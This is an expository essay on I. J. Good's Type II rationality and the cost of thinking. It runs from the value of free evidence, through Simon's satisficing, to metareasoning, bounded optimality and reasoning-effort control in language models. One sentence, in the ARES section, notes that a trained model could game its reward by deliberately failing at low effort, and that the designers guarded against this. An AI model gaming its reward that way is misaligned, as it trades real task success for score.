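Sometimes one can calculate the weight of evidence exactly, or at least find a lower bound for it. About one in 115 odd 100-digit numbers is prime. The Miller–Rabin test, a standard way of finding large primes, passes every prime and passes any other odd number at most a quarter of the time. Each pass therefore adds at least 6 decibans of evidence that the number is prime, and five passes raise the probability that such a number is prime from 0.9 per cent to at least about 90 per cent.

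Savage saw the same difficulty. In an article of 1967 he considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with his theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would entail paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate". (The journal misprinted the passage, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* has the wording of his draft.)

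If the prize for naming the digit is £10, a guess is worth £1 on average and a computed answer £10, so the computation seems to be worth £9. But anyone who satisfies the ordinary axioms already gives the right digit a probability of 1, so the computation is worth nothing to them. Dynamic probability removes this particular contradiction. You compute the digit if that costs less than £9 and guess otherwise.

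Ian Hacking answered Savage in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, with a proposal close to Good's. A person can know p and know that p implies q, but still not know q because they have never put the two together. Hacking therefore tied certainty to what a person knows, not to everything that follows from it. Consistency then protects you less, because an opponent who has computed the digit can take your money without knowing anything about the world that you don't.

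Good tried another answer in 1983. He imagined an accomplice who knows the digit and describes it to you only as "the number I have in mind". You can be uncertain about that number without breaking any axiom. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this changes the subject of your uncertainty from a necessary truth to a guessing game about it. Once you add that the accomplice's number is the digit of π, the ordinary axioms require certainty again, so the accomplice may help you judge a probability but cannot replace P_t.

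Good left it to judgment how P_t should change before a proof is found. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave a formal theory in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements, and sets them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If no such strategy predicts the digits of π better than chance, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 0.1 for digits the algorithm has not had time to compute, while the price of every provable statement tends to 1. These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. *Logical Induction* shows that an orderly P_t is possible, but it gives no way to decide whether a particular digit is worth computing.

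### What free evidence is worth

Deciding when to stop thinking requires knowing how much a decision gains from further information. Good supplied the basic theorem in a three-page note of 1967, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked whether someone betting on a horse called Eclipse should use the probability given only that the champion jockey will ride, or the probability given everything the bettor knows. If a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, both are correct, and it is hard to say why anyone should prefer the second.

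Good answered that the second leads to better decisions on average. Suppose an act is worth +10 if H is true and −10 if it is false, declining is worth 0, and P(H) is 0.6. The expected value of acting now is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Suppose also that a test gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not H is true.

- It favours H with probability 0.56. H then has a probability of 86 per cent, and acting is worth 7.14.
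- It counts against H with probability 0.44. H then has a probability of 27 per cent, acting is worth −4.55, and you decline.

With the test, the decision is worth 0.56 × 7.14 = 4. The test is worth buying only if it costs less than 2.

The proof needs only one inequality. Let u_ij be the utility of act j when hypothesis H_i is true, and let the E_k be the possible results of a free observation. Define

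$$f(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

This is what act j contributes to expected utility through the cases where the result is E_k. Someone who acts now must pick one act for all the results, and gets the largest total that a single act can give. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result and then add up. Since the best act for a given result does at least as well there as any other,

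$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The two sides are equal only if the same act is best whatever the result. In the example, a test that is right 55 per cent of the time has no value, because even an unfavourable result leaves H more probable than not. Its expected weight of evidence is still positive, which is one reason Good called weight of evidence a quasi-utility.

Ayer asked about evidence already in hand, while the theorem is about gathering more. Good answered this possible objection by comparing a person's existing evidence to a record and counting each consultation of the record as an observation. As long as consulting the record takes almost no effort, it is worth continuing until one has consulted all of it.

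Good claimed little originality for the theorem, and others had reached versions of it before him. Savage proved one in 1954, and Ramsey sketched another in two manuscript pages from the 1920s, which Brian Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) adds an argument that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published in 1931 and that later writers largely overlooked. She considered a card lying face down. The chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13 if you know only that it came from a full pack, but 1/5 if you also notice a mark on the back and know that a fifth of the marked cards are court cards. She showed that someone who makes a series of bets has at least as high a total expected gain with the fuller information as without it. Good's argument, unlike hers, covers any single decision.

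Skyrms showed that the theorem also applies to thinking, where you observe nothing new. The main condition is that you regard the coming change of mind as learning, which implies that your present probability equals the average of the probabilities you expect to have afterwards. The digit of π meets this condition, because you expect to end at 1 with probability 0.1 and at 0 with probability 0.9, which averages to your present 0.1. Brainwashing does not meet it, as in Skyrms's example of a prisoner who is about to receive a "mindworm" that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, and who therefore has no reason to want the experiment.

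### When looking first is a mistake

Good himself qualified the theorem in 1974, in a note called "A Little Learning Can Be Dangerous". The theorem is about what the person deciding expects, and a better-informed onlooker may expect the evidence to do harm. In the example above, a friend who knows that H is true expects you to gain 10 if you act at once. If you run the test first, it has a 20 per cent chance of misleading you into declining, so the friend expects you to gain only 8.

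Information can also leave a person worse off because of how others react. Gregory Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which two players do not know which of two states they are in, and each earns 2. If the second player learns the state, and the first knows this, the second earns at most 1.5. In either state, the informed player would be tempted away from the safe move that served them both. The first player foresees this and switches to a move that protects only themselves. Osborne held that this can happen only in games, because a person deciding alone can always ignore what they learn.

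Wheeler disagrees, and the objection bears directly on Good because it concerns people whose probabilities are ranges. In the earlier bet, which pays +10 or −10, P(H) is exactly 0.6. Suppose Y is an unrelated event whose probability you can place only between 0.1 and 0.9, and somebody offers to tell you for free whether H and Y match, meaning that both are true or both are false. Either answer would widen the probability of H from exactly 0.6 to a range of 0.14 to 0.93, an effect statisticians call dilation. A cautious person who judges each act by the worst probability in the range values the bet at 2 before the answer and at −7.1 after it. Once told, they will decline the bet and get nothing, so they should pay up to 2 not to be told.

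This result is partly due to the cautious rule. The theorem still holds for any single probability of Y. Good often assumed a single probability for simplicity and could do so here, but he would give up the range in just the kind of case it was meant for.

The theorem also depends on how one defines expected utility. Good used Savage's theory, which separates acts from the states of the world. Evidential decision theory instead values an act by how good it would be to learn that you had chosen it, and Skyrms shows that the theorem fails under that theory. In his example, adapted from Newcomb's problem, you may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. An experimenter has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. She now offers you a free look inside, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who look.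 Evidential reasoners know that after looking they will take both boxes, whatever they see. Taking both would be evidence that the million is not there, so they refuse to look. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, instead advise making your act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first only when looking is a way of doing so.

### Charging for thought

For most decisions, these exceptions matter less than the fact that thinking takes time and so is not "free". Good's principle of Type II rationality is to maximize expected utility after allowing for that time.

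Good developed the idea over two decades. In his 1951 lecture, published in 1952, he generalized Abraham Wald's theory of statistical decisions and related it to rational behaviour. Wald had already weighed the cost of observations against their benefits, and a cost for thinking is a natural addition. In *How Rational Should a Manager be?* (1962), Good urged managers to learn a little of the language of rationality, to judge which of two probabilities or utilities is larger, and to understand what it means to be reasonably consistent. The name "Type II rationality" was in print by December 1971, when Good used it in *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* and cited the 1962 paper as the source of the definition.

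The bet shows how the principle sets a stopping point. Suppose each hour of thought is spent on an independent line of reasoning that reaches the right answer about H 80 per cent of the time. An hour would then provide as much evidence as one test.

| Hours of thought | Value of the decision | Net value at 1 an hour | Net value at 0.4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.60 |
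| 2 | 4.32 | 2.32 | 3.52 |
| 3 | 4.96 | 1.96 | 3.76 |
| 4 | 5.11 | 1.11 | 3.51 |

If an hour of your time is worth 1, you should think for one hour and then decide. If it is worth 0.4, you should think for three, even though the second hour adds only 0.32. The second hour adds so little because if the second line of reasoning contradicts the first, you are back where you started and need a third to break the tie. So it is risky to stop just because the next step would gain less than the time it takes is worth. Planning two hours and taking the third only if the first two lines of reasoning disagree is better still, and brings the net value to 4.03. Turing's sequential scoring saved work in the same way.

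Real decisions rarely come with such a table. Drawing one up also takes thought, and deciding how much thought to give it starts a regress that designers of AI programs later had to deal with.

### Good enough, or best after costs

Herbert Simon, an American economist and a founder of AI, also assumed that time to think is limited, but he proposed a different rule for when to stop. In 1955 he set out to replace the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that suits the information and computing power that organisms actually have. His reasoner "satisfices", which means that it sets a standard, examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets it.

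Satisficing and Type II rationality can produce identical behaviour. Suppose a car seller receives offers one at a time, each costing 2 to obtain and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A satisficer who accepts the first offer of at least 60 sells for 80 on average after an average of 2.5 offers, for a net 75. A standard of 95 raises the average sale price to 97.5 but takes 20 offers on average, so the seller nets only 57.5. A seller using Type II rationality also takes the first offer above some standard, but calculates which standard gives the highest expected net return. Here the best standard is 80, which nets 80 on average.

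To find that number, though, Good's seller has to know how the offers vary, whereas Simon's seller needs only a standard, and can lower it if no acceptable offer comes. Simon later distinguished "substantive" rationality, which is about whether behaviour suits a person's goals under the given constraints, from "procedural" rationality, which is about how the person decides. Type II rationality is somewhere between the two, because it involves judging a way of thinking by its results while also counting the time and effort it takes. A seller can use it to tell when a standard is too low, but it requires probabilities and utilities that the seller may not have.

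### Permission to be non-Bayesian

Good argued that the time and effort of thinking justified his use of methods that many Bayesians rejected. A full Bayesian analysis requires a prior over every alternative, while a significance test requires only the hypothesis being tested. Under Type II rationality, the simpler method is the better choice if it gives nearly as good a decision for much less work. Good called this the Bayes/non-Bayes compromise, and remarked in the 1971 letter that Hegel and Marx would call it a synthesis. He required that the user not have seen the method contradict the axioms.

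One of Good's later devices is an example of this compromise. A significance test reports a P-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true. The same P-value is weaker evidence against the hypothesis in a large sample than in a small one. Good suggested multiplying it by √(N/100), where N is the sample size, and capping the result at 1/2. For the 90,000 draws from the urn, the correction multiplies the P-value of 4.55 per cent by 30, so the reported value becomes 1/2 and the apparent evidence against the hypothesis disappears. The correction takes one line of arithmetic and requires no prior, though it is only a rule of thumb.

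Isaac Levi recounts in *Compromising Bayesianism* that in 1947 Good bet the statistician M. S. Bartlett, though not for money, that the predominant philosophy of statistics a century later would be Bayesian. By 1979 Good expected a synthesis instead. Levi thinks Good looked for compromises mainly because the Bayesian ideals are so demanding in practice, since nobody can give exact probabilities and utilities for everything. Levi himself argued for indeterminate probabilities.

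Taking the cost of thinking into account rules out some shortcuts when there are figures to go on. Suppose a firm has to choose between two package designs. A quick test picks the worse one 8 per cent of the time and a full analysis 5 per cent, and the analysis costs £300. If a wrong choice loses £500, the analysis saves only £15 on average, so the firm should skip it. If a wrong choice loses £50,000, the analysis saves £1,500 on average, and skipping it is a mistake even if the quick test happens to pick the right design. Without such figures, a critic can fairly complain that the cost of thinking will excuse any shortcut, because whoever skipped the analysis can say afterwards that it would not have been worth the trouble.

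The weak point is the 3 per cent difference between the two error rates, because somebody has to estimate it without doing the analysis, and a lazy analyst can guess low. For recurring decisions, the firm can check the estimate by running the full analysis on a random one in fifty and comparing the results, at an average cost of £6 a decision. For a one-off decision there is no such record, so the firm relies on the judgment of the person who would have to do the analysis.

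Good's condition about contradictions has a similar loophole, because a person who never checks a method against the axioms will never find a contradiction. His own theorem partly closes it. When the theorem's assumptions hold and checking takes no time or effort, refusing to check cannot raise expected utility. Anyone who refuses therefore has to estimate how much time or effort checking would take, and other people can dispute that estimate.

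## How AI programs count the cost of computation

Good used chess to apply Type II rationality to a machine. Every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play on both sides, but in most positions nobody can calculate which, so a player's probability of winning is a dynamic probability. "A Five-Year Plan for Automatic Chess" (1967) describes how a program might use such probabilities, and Good returned to the subject in 1977.

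### Good's chess program

Chess players count material in pawns. Good treated a lead in material as weight of evidence that the side ahead will win. Adding weights multiplies the odds. If an extra pawn triples the odds, an extra bishop, worth 3.25 pawns, multiplies them by 3^3.25, or about 35.5. From even odds, the pawn raises the probability of winning to 75 per cent and the bishop to 97 per cent. This assumes that the pieces contribute independently, which is only roughly true. Two bishops, for example, are usually worth more than twice one bishop.

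Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, uses a similar conversion. The log-odds of a win rise linearly with the engine's evaluation, and its developers set the scale so that an evaluation of +1 means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equal opponent. That is lower than Good's 75 per cent for a pawn, mainly because strong engines draw most level games and Stockfish counts draws separately.

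A program also has to decide which positions to analyse further. In Appendix H of the 1967 paper, Good defined the "agitation" of a position as the average amount by which one more unit of analysis would change its value, up or down. The program should continue analysing a position while its agitation, multiplied by the probability that the position will arise in the game, exceeds some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.008. A position with an agitation of 0.05 and a 20 per cent chance of arising scores 0.01, so the program keeps analysing it. A position with an agitation of 0.3 but only a 2 per cent chance of arising scores 0.006, so the program stops analysing it. A program short of time can raise the threshold.

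The rule takes little computation to apply, but it measures how much a value will change, not whether the change will affect the choice of move. Suppose move A is valued at 0.6 and move B at 0.4. If more analysis would shift B by 0.1 either way, B would end at 0.5 or 0.3, and the program would still play A. The analysis is worth nothing, although B's agitation is 0.1. If the analysis would instead shift B by 0.3 either way, with equal chance, then half the time B would rise to 0.7 and the program would gain 0.1 by switching. That analysis is worth 0.05, before subtracting anything for the computation it uses.

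### The value of computation

Eric Horvitz and colleagues in 1989, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in "Principles of Metareasoning" (1991), based the choice of computations on this kind of gain. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a computation c, for a program with beliefs b, as

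$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\left[\max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b'] - \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b]\right] - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

Here b′ stands for the program's beliefs after the computation, a for an act and U for its utility. The bracket contains the gain from choosing with the new beliefs instead of the old ones, averaged over the computation's possible results. This is the gain in Good's theorem on free evidence, with a deduction for the computation. The program runs the computation with the highest value, and acts when no computation has a positive value.

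This version of the formula treats each computation as if it were the last, which can make a program stop too early. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Evacuating a city costs 1 and failing to evacuate one that suffers heavy damage costs 20, so evacuating is the better choice when the probability of such damage is above 5 per cent. Each city starts at 10 per cent. One reassuring computer simulation lowers that to exactly 5 per cent, where the two choices are equally good, and an alarming one only confirms the decision to evacuate. A single simulation is therefore worth nothing. But two reassuring simulations lower the probability to 3.3 per cent, and leaving the city alone then saves 0.33. Both simulations are reassuring 85.5 per cent of the time,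 so the pair is worth about 0.29.

Nicholas Hay, Russell and colleagues dealt with such cases in 2012 by treating thinking as a sequential decision problem, like a game played against one's own uncertainty. It has four parts:

- The states are the program's possible beliefs, such as a probability of damage for each city.
- The moves are the available computations, plus one that stops thinking and acts.
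- The transition probabilities describe how each computation may change the beliefs.
- Each computation has a cost, and stopping earns the expected utility of the best act on current beliefs.

The full value of a computation is its value if the program then continues in the best possible way. In the tornado example, the manager would run a second simulation only if the first was reassuring, for an average of 1.9 simulations. This plan is worthwhile if each simulation costs less than 0.15.

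*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same weighing of costs and benefits to AI agents that operate computer screens, for which thinking and acting are not always clearly separate. Such an agent may have to click on something to get an observation, and a tool may both return information and change the screen. The cost of a computation can therefore include side effects as well as time.

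### Paying for the choice of computations

Working out the value of each computation is itself a computation. If it takes time, a careful program should check whether it is worth doing. That check is also a computation, so the same problem arises again.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) state the objection formally in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Let U be the utility of a plan and C the cost of evaluating it. An agent that maximizes U − C instead of U, hoping for an easier problem, still has to find the best of the same set of plans, and evaluating U′ = U − C has its own cost, C′. Subtracting C′ creates another problem of the same kind, and each new problem is usually harder than the last. They conclude that no agent can fully account for the cost of its own deliberation.

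Their alternative assumes that something will interrupt the agent at an unpredictable time. The agent draws options at random, favouring those it already considers promising, and accepts the first that is good enough. If one option in a thousand is good enough, it inspects about a thousand on average, whether there are a million options or a billion. The theory represents all the limits on the agent's resources with a single number, which someone still has to choose.

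Ortega and colleagues reject metareasoning as a complete theory, but accept that agents can use it. A program can stop the regress at one level and still benefit, provided that choosing computations takes little computation compared with carrying them out. It can also count the computation used for choosing. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent built on a language model has a fixed budget of calls to the model, which covers both deciding what to do next and doing the work. If it has 100 calls and uses 40 for control, only 60 are left for the task. The control is useful only if those 60 calls achieve more than 100 poorly directed ones.

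### Choosing the program instead

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian read Type II rationality as requiring an agent, at each decision, to carry out whichever possible sequence of computations leads to the best result after costs. In chess with a time limit for each move, the agent must carry out the analysis that finds the best move of all those that finish in time. They blamed the difficulty of achieving Type II rationality on this requirement, since finding the best sequence may take far longer than carrying it out. They called Good's own chess procedure fairly simple and nearly practical, but far from optimal.

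Good can be read less strictly than this. He wrote of maximizing *expected* utility, and his agitation rule is a fixed policy for every position, so it is already part of a program's design. Russell and Subramanian acknowledged in a footnote that Good may have meant the design of an agent in general, though they thought his discussions suggested he meant single decisions.

Their own proposal was bounded optimality, a term Horvitz had used in 1987. A program is bounded-optimal if it does as well as any program could on its machine and in its environment:

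$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

M is the machine, 𝓛_M is the set of programs it can run, **E** is the set of environments the program may face, with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of what happens when the program runs. Time spent thinking, or thinking about thinking, lowers V only through its effect on results, so it doesn't need to be counted separately at each level.

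A bounded-optimal program must also exist. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score under tournament rules. By contrast, a program that searches every line to the end of the game would choose perfect moves but would run out of time and lose.

In a small example from the 1995 paper, the best program depends on the environment. A machine has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. When a deadline arrives, the machine uses the best answer it has produced.

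| Program | Value if the deadline is at 10 seconds | Average value if the deadline is equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 7-second procedure alone | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 2-second procedure, then 5-second procedure | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The slow procedure is best when the deadline is known, but the machine does better by getting a rough answer first when the deadline is random. Russell and Subramanian applied the same analysis to a mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives, and proved that their programs were optimal for this simple class of machine.

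The definition assumes that the designer knows the utility function and how likely each environment is, and can find the best program. Russell and Subramanian did not claim to know which program was best for chess on that 8-megabyte computer. The designer now does the work of choosing, instead of the program, and does it once for many decisions. This works well for sorting millions of letters, but is less help for a decision that happens once. A program that keeps learning may have no stable best design, and may have to rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete.

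They therefore defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets it if, on hard enough problems, it would do as well as any other program if its own machine were faster by some fixed factor. In their setting, a program that tries procedures with deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, can handle an unknown deadline if its machine is about four times faster.

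### Learning which computations to run

Callaway and colleagues wrote a program that learns a rule for choosing computations. They noted that the value of a simulation, before any penalty for computation, lies between its value if you must act immediately afterwards and the value of knowing everything. To estimate the net value, their program takes a weighted average of these two figures and a third, the value of knowing everything relevant to that simulation, and subtracts a penalty for computation. It learns the weights by trial and error on practice problems.

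In one test, the program chose among two to five options with unknown chances of success, and could first run up to 24 simulated trials at a cost of between 0.0001 and 0.1 each. Using its learned rule, it scored 0.654 on average after costs, against 0.660 for the best possible policy. The rule that treats each computation as the last scored 0.60, and always thinking for as long as possible scored 0.20. An earlier approximation by Hay and colleagues scored marginally higher than the learned rule, at 0.656, but it works directly only when each computation bears on a single option. On planning problems, where one computation can bear on several plans, the learned rule scored 0.392, against 0.368 for an extended version of the approximation.

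The tornado scenario also tested whether metareasoning improves decisions enough to justify the time it takes. Choosing a simulation took a few milliseconds, which the researchers rounded up to 3.6 seconds, while each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. With one-hour simulations, this overhead reduced the number that fit into 24 hours from 24 to 23. The program still made better evacuation decisions than one that divided its simulations evenly among the cities. The storm and the costs were hypothetical, and the calculation left out the time needed to train the program. Bounded optimality also leaves out this kind of work by the designer.

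Psychologists apply the same idea to people. Resource-rational analysis asks which way of thinking would make the best use of a person's limited time and mental capacity, and compares the answer with what people do. A mental shortcut that looks like an error may turn out to be a good use of those limited resources. The approach also suggests a difference between people and machines. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) finds that AI models write more on the puzzles that take people longer. But on any given puzzle, people's successful attempts are longer than their failed ones, while the reverse is true of the models. One possible explanation is that people give up when they expect no progress. The comparison does not show that the models' extra reasoning was wasted, since that would require measuring how their chance of success changes with each further step.

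### Reasoning effort in language models

Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers charge for it by the token. De Sabbata and colleagues trained two small Llama models to reason only when it helps. The reward for a piece of reasoning z, on a question x with correct answer y, is

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid z, x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} - \gamma \times \text{length of } z$$

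where π is the probability the model gives to the answer and γ is the price per token. Compared with a standard method that rewards only correct answers, the larger model used 32 per cent fewer tokens (146 instead of 215) and its accuracy rose from 61.9 to 63.5 per cent. The smaller model used 23 per cent fewer, and wrote about twice as much on hard questions as on easy ones. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) takes this as evidence that the theory works in modern systems, but notes that the method only tunes reasoning the models could already do.

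The first term in the reward is an amount of information, which Good would have called a quasi-utility. Like agitation, it has the flaw that it can reward reasoning that doesn't change the answer. If reasoning raises the probability of the right answer from 0.6 to 0.9, the model earns a reward of 0.41 before costs, even if it would have given that answer anyway.

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, trained a small language model to choose low, medium or high reasoning effort for a larger one at each step of a long task. They trained it on successful runs, using the lowest effort that reproduced the right action in all three attempts. On two tests they then added reinforcement learning, which gave 5 points for success minus the average penalty for the effort chosen (0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high). They applied the penalty only to successful runs, because otherwise the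 small model could save points by failing at low effort. Under this scheme, always using high effort scores better than always using low effort only if it succeeds more than 1.2 times as often.

| Test | Success at fixed high effort | Success with ARES | Reasoning tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 54.8% | 58.5% | 52.7% |
| Web research | 42.7% | 41.3% | 41.8% |
| Website tasks | 45.0% | 46.5% | 45.3% |

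The savings cover only the larger model's tokens and exclude the few sentences the small model writes at each step. On a fourth test, airline customer service, fixing the effort at medium matched ARES's 42 per cent success rate and used 26 per cent fewer tokens. Fixed high effort succeeded only 38 per cent of the time. Designers should therefore check whether a constant setting works well enough before they add metareasoning.

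Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, study agents that reread a whole project to change one line of code. Their agent estimates which files and steps a task needs, tries the smallest plausible plan, and widens its search only if a check fails. It succeeded on all 121 simulated edits, at a cost 85 per cent lower than that of the most successful conventional strategy and 16 per cent lower than that of a stronger rival that already adapted its search. However, the simulation assumed that every agent was able to make the edit, and in a trial with a real model, GPT-4o, there was less unnecessary reading to begin with. The method also needs a reliable check, because the agent will stop too soon if the check wrongly passes a small plan.

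### Who cites Good

Good's name appears in only part of this literature.

| Work | Where it traces the idea of counting the cost of thinking |
|---|---|
| Russell and Subramanian | Good (1971) and Simon (1976) |
| Hüllermeier and colleagues | several authors, with Good as an early proponent |
| Callaway and colleagues | Horvitz and colleagues; Russell and Wefald; Hay and colleagues |
| De Sabbata and colleagues | Russell and Wefald |
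| *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* | Russell and Wefald; Hay and colleagues |
| Ortega and colleagues | Shlomo Zilberstein (2008) |
| Yang and colleagues | research on routing questions between models and on adaptive reasoning |
| Yin and Feng | a 2020 paper on the bounded rationality of artificial agents, among others |

In *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021), Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues give Good the clearest credit. They name him as the source of the term "type II rationality" and apply the idea to software that searches for the best learning algorithm for a dataset. Such software has to decide which algorithms to try first and when to stop searching, but the researchers doubt that existing tools make these decisions optimally.

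Most later researchers in the table who use the value of computation reached it through Russell and Wefald. Russell was discussing Good's chess procedure by 1995, but that does not show that the formula came from Good. The American engineer Ronald Howard had published a general theory of the value of information in 1966, and it needs only a small change to apply to computations instead of observations. The ARES team seems to have reached the idea independently. Its objective, success minus a penalty for each token, has the form of Type II rationality, but the team's account of earlier work mentions neither Good nor metareasoning and starts from the expense of running language models.
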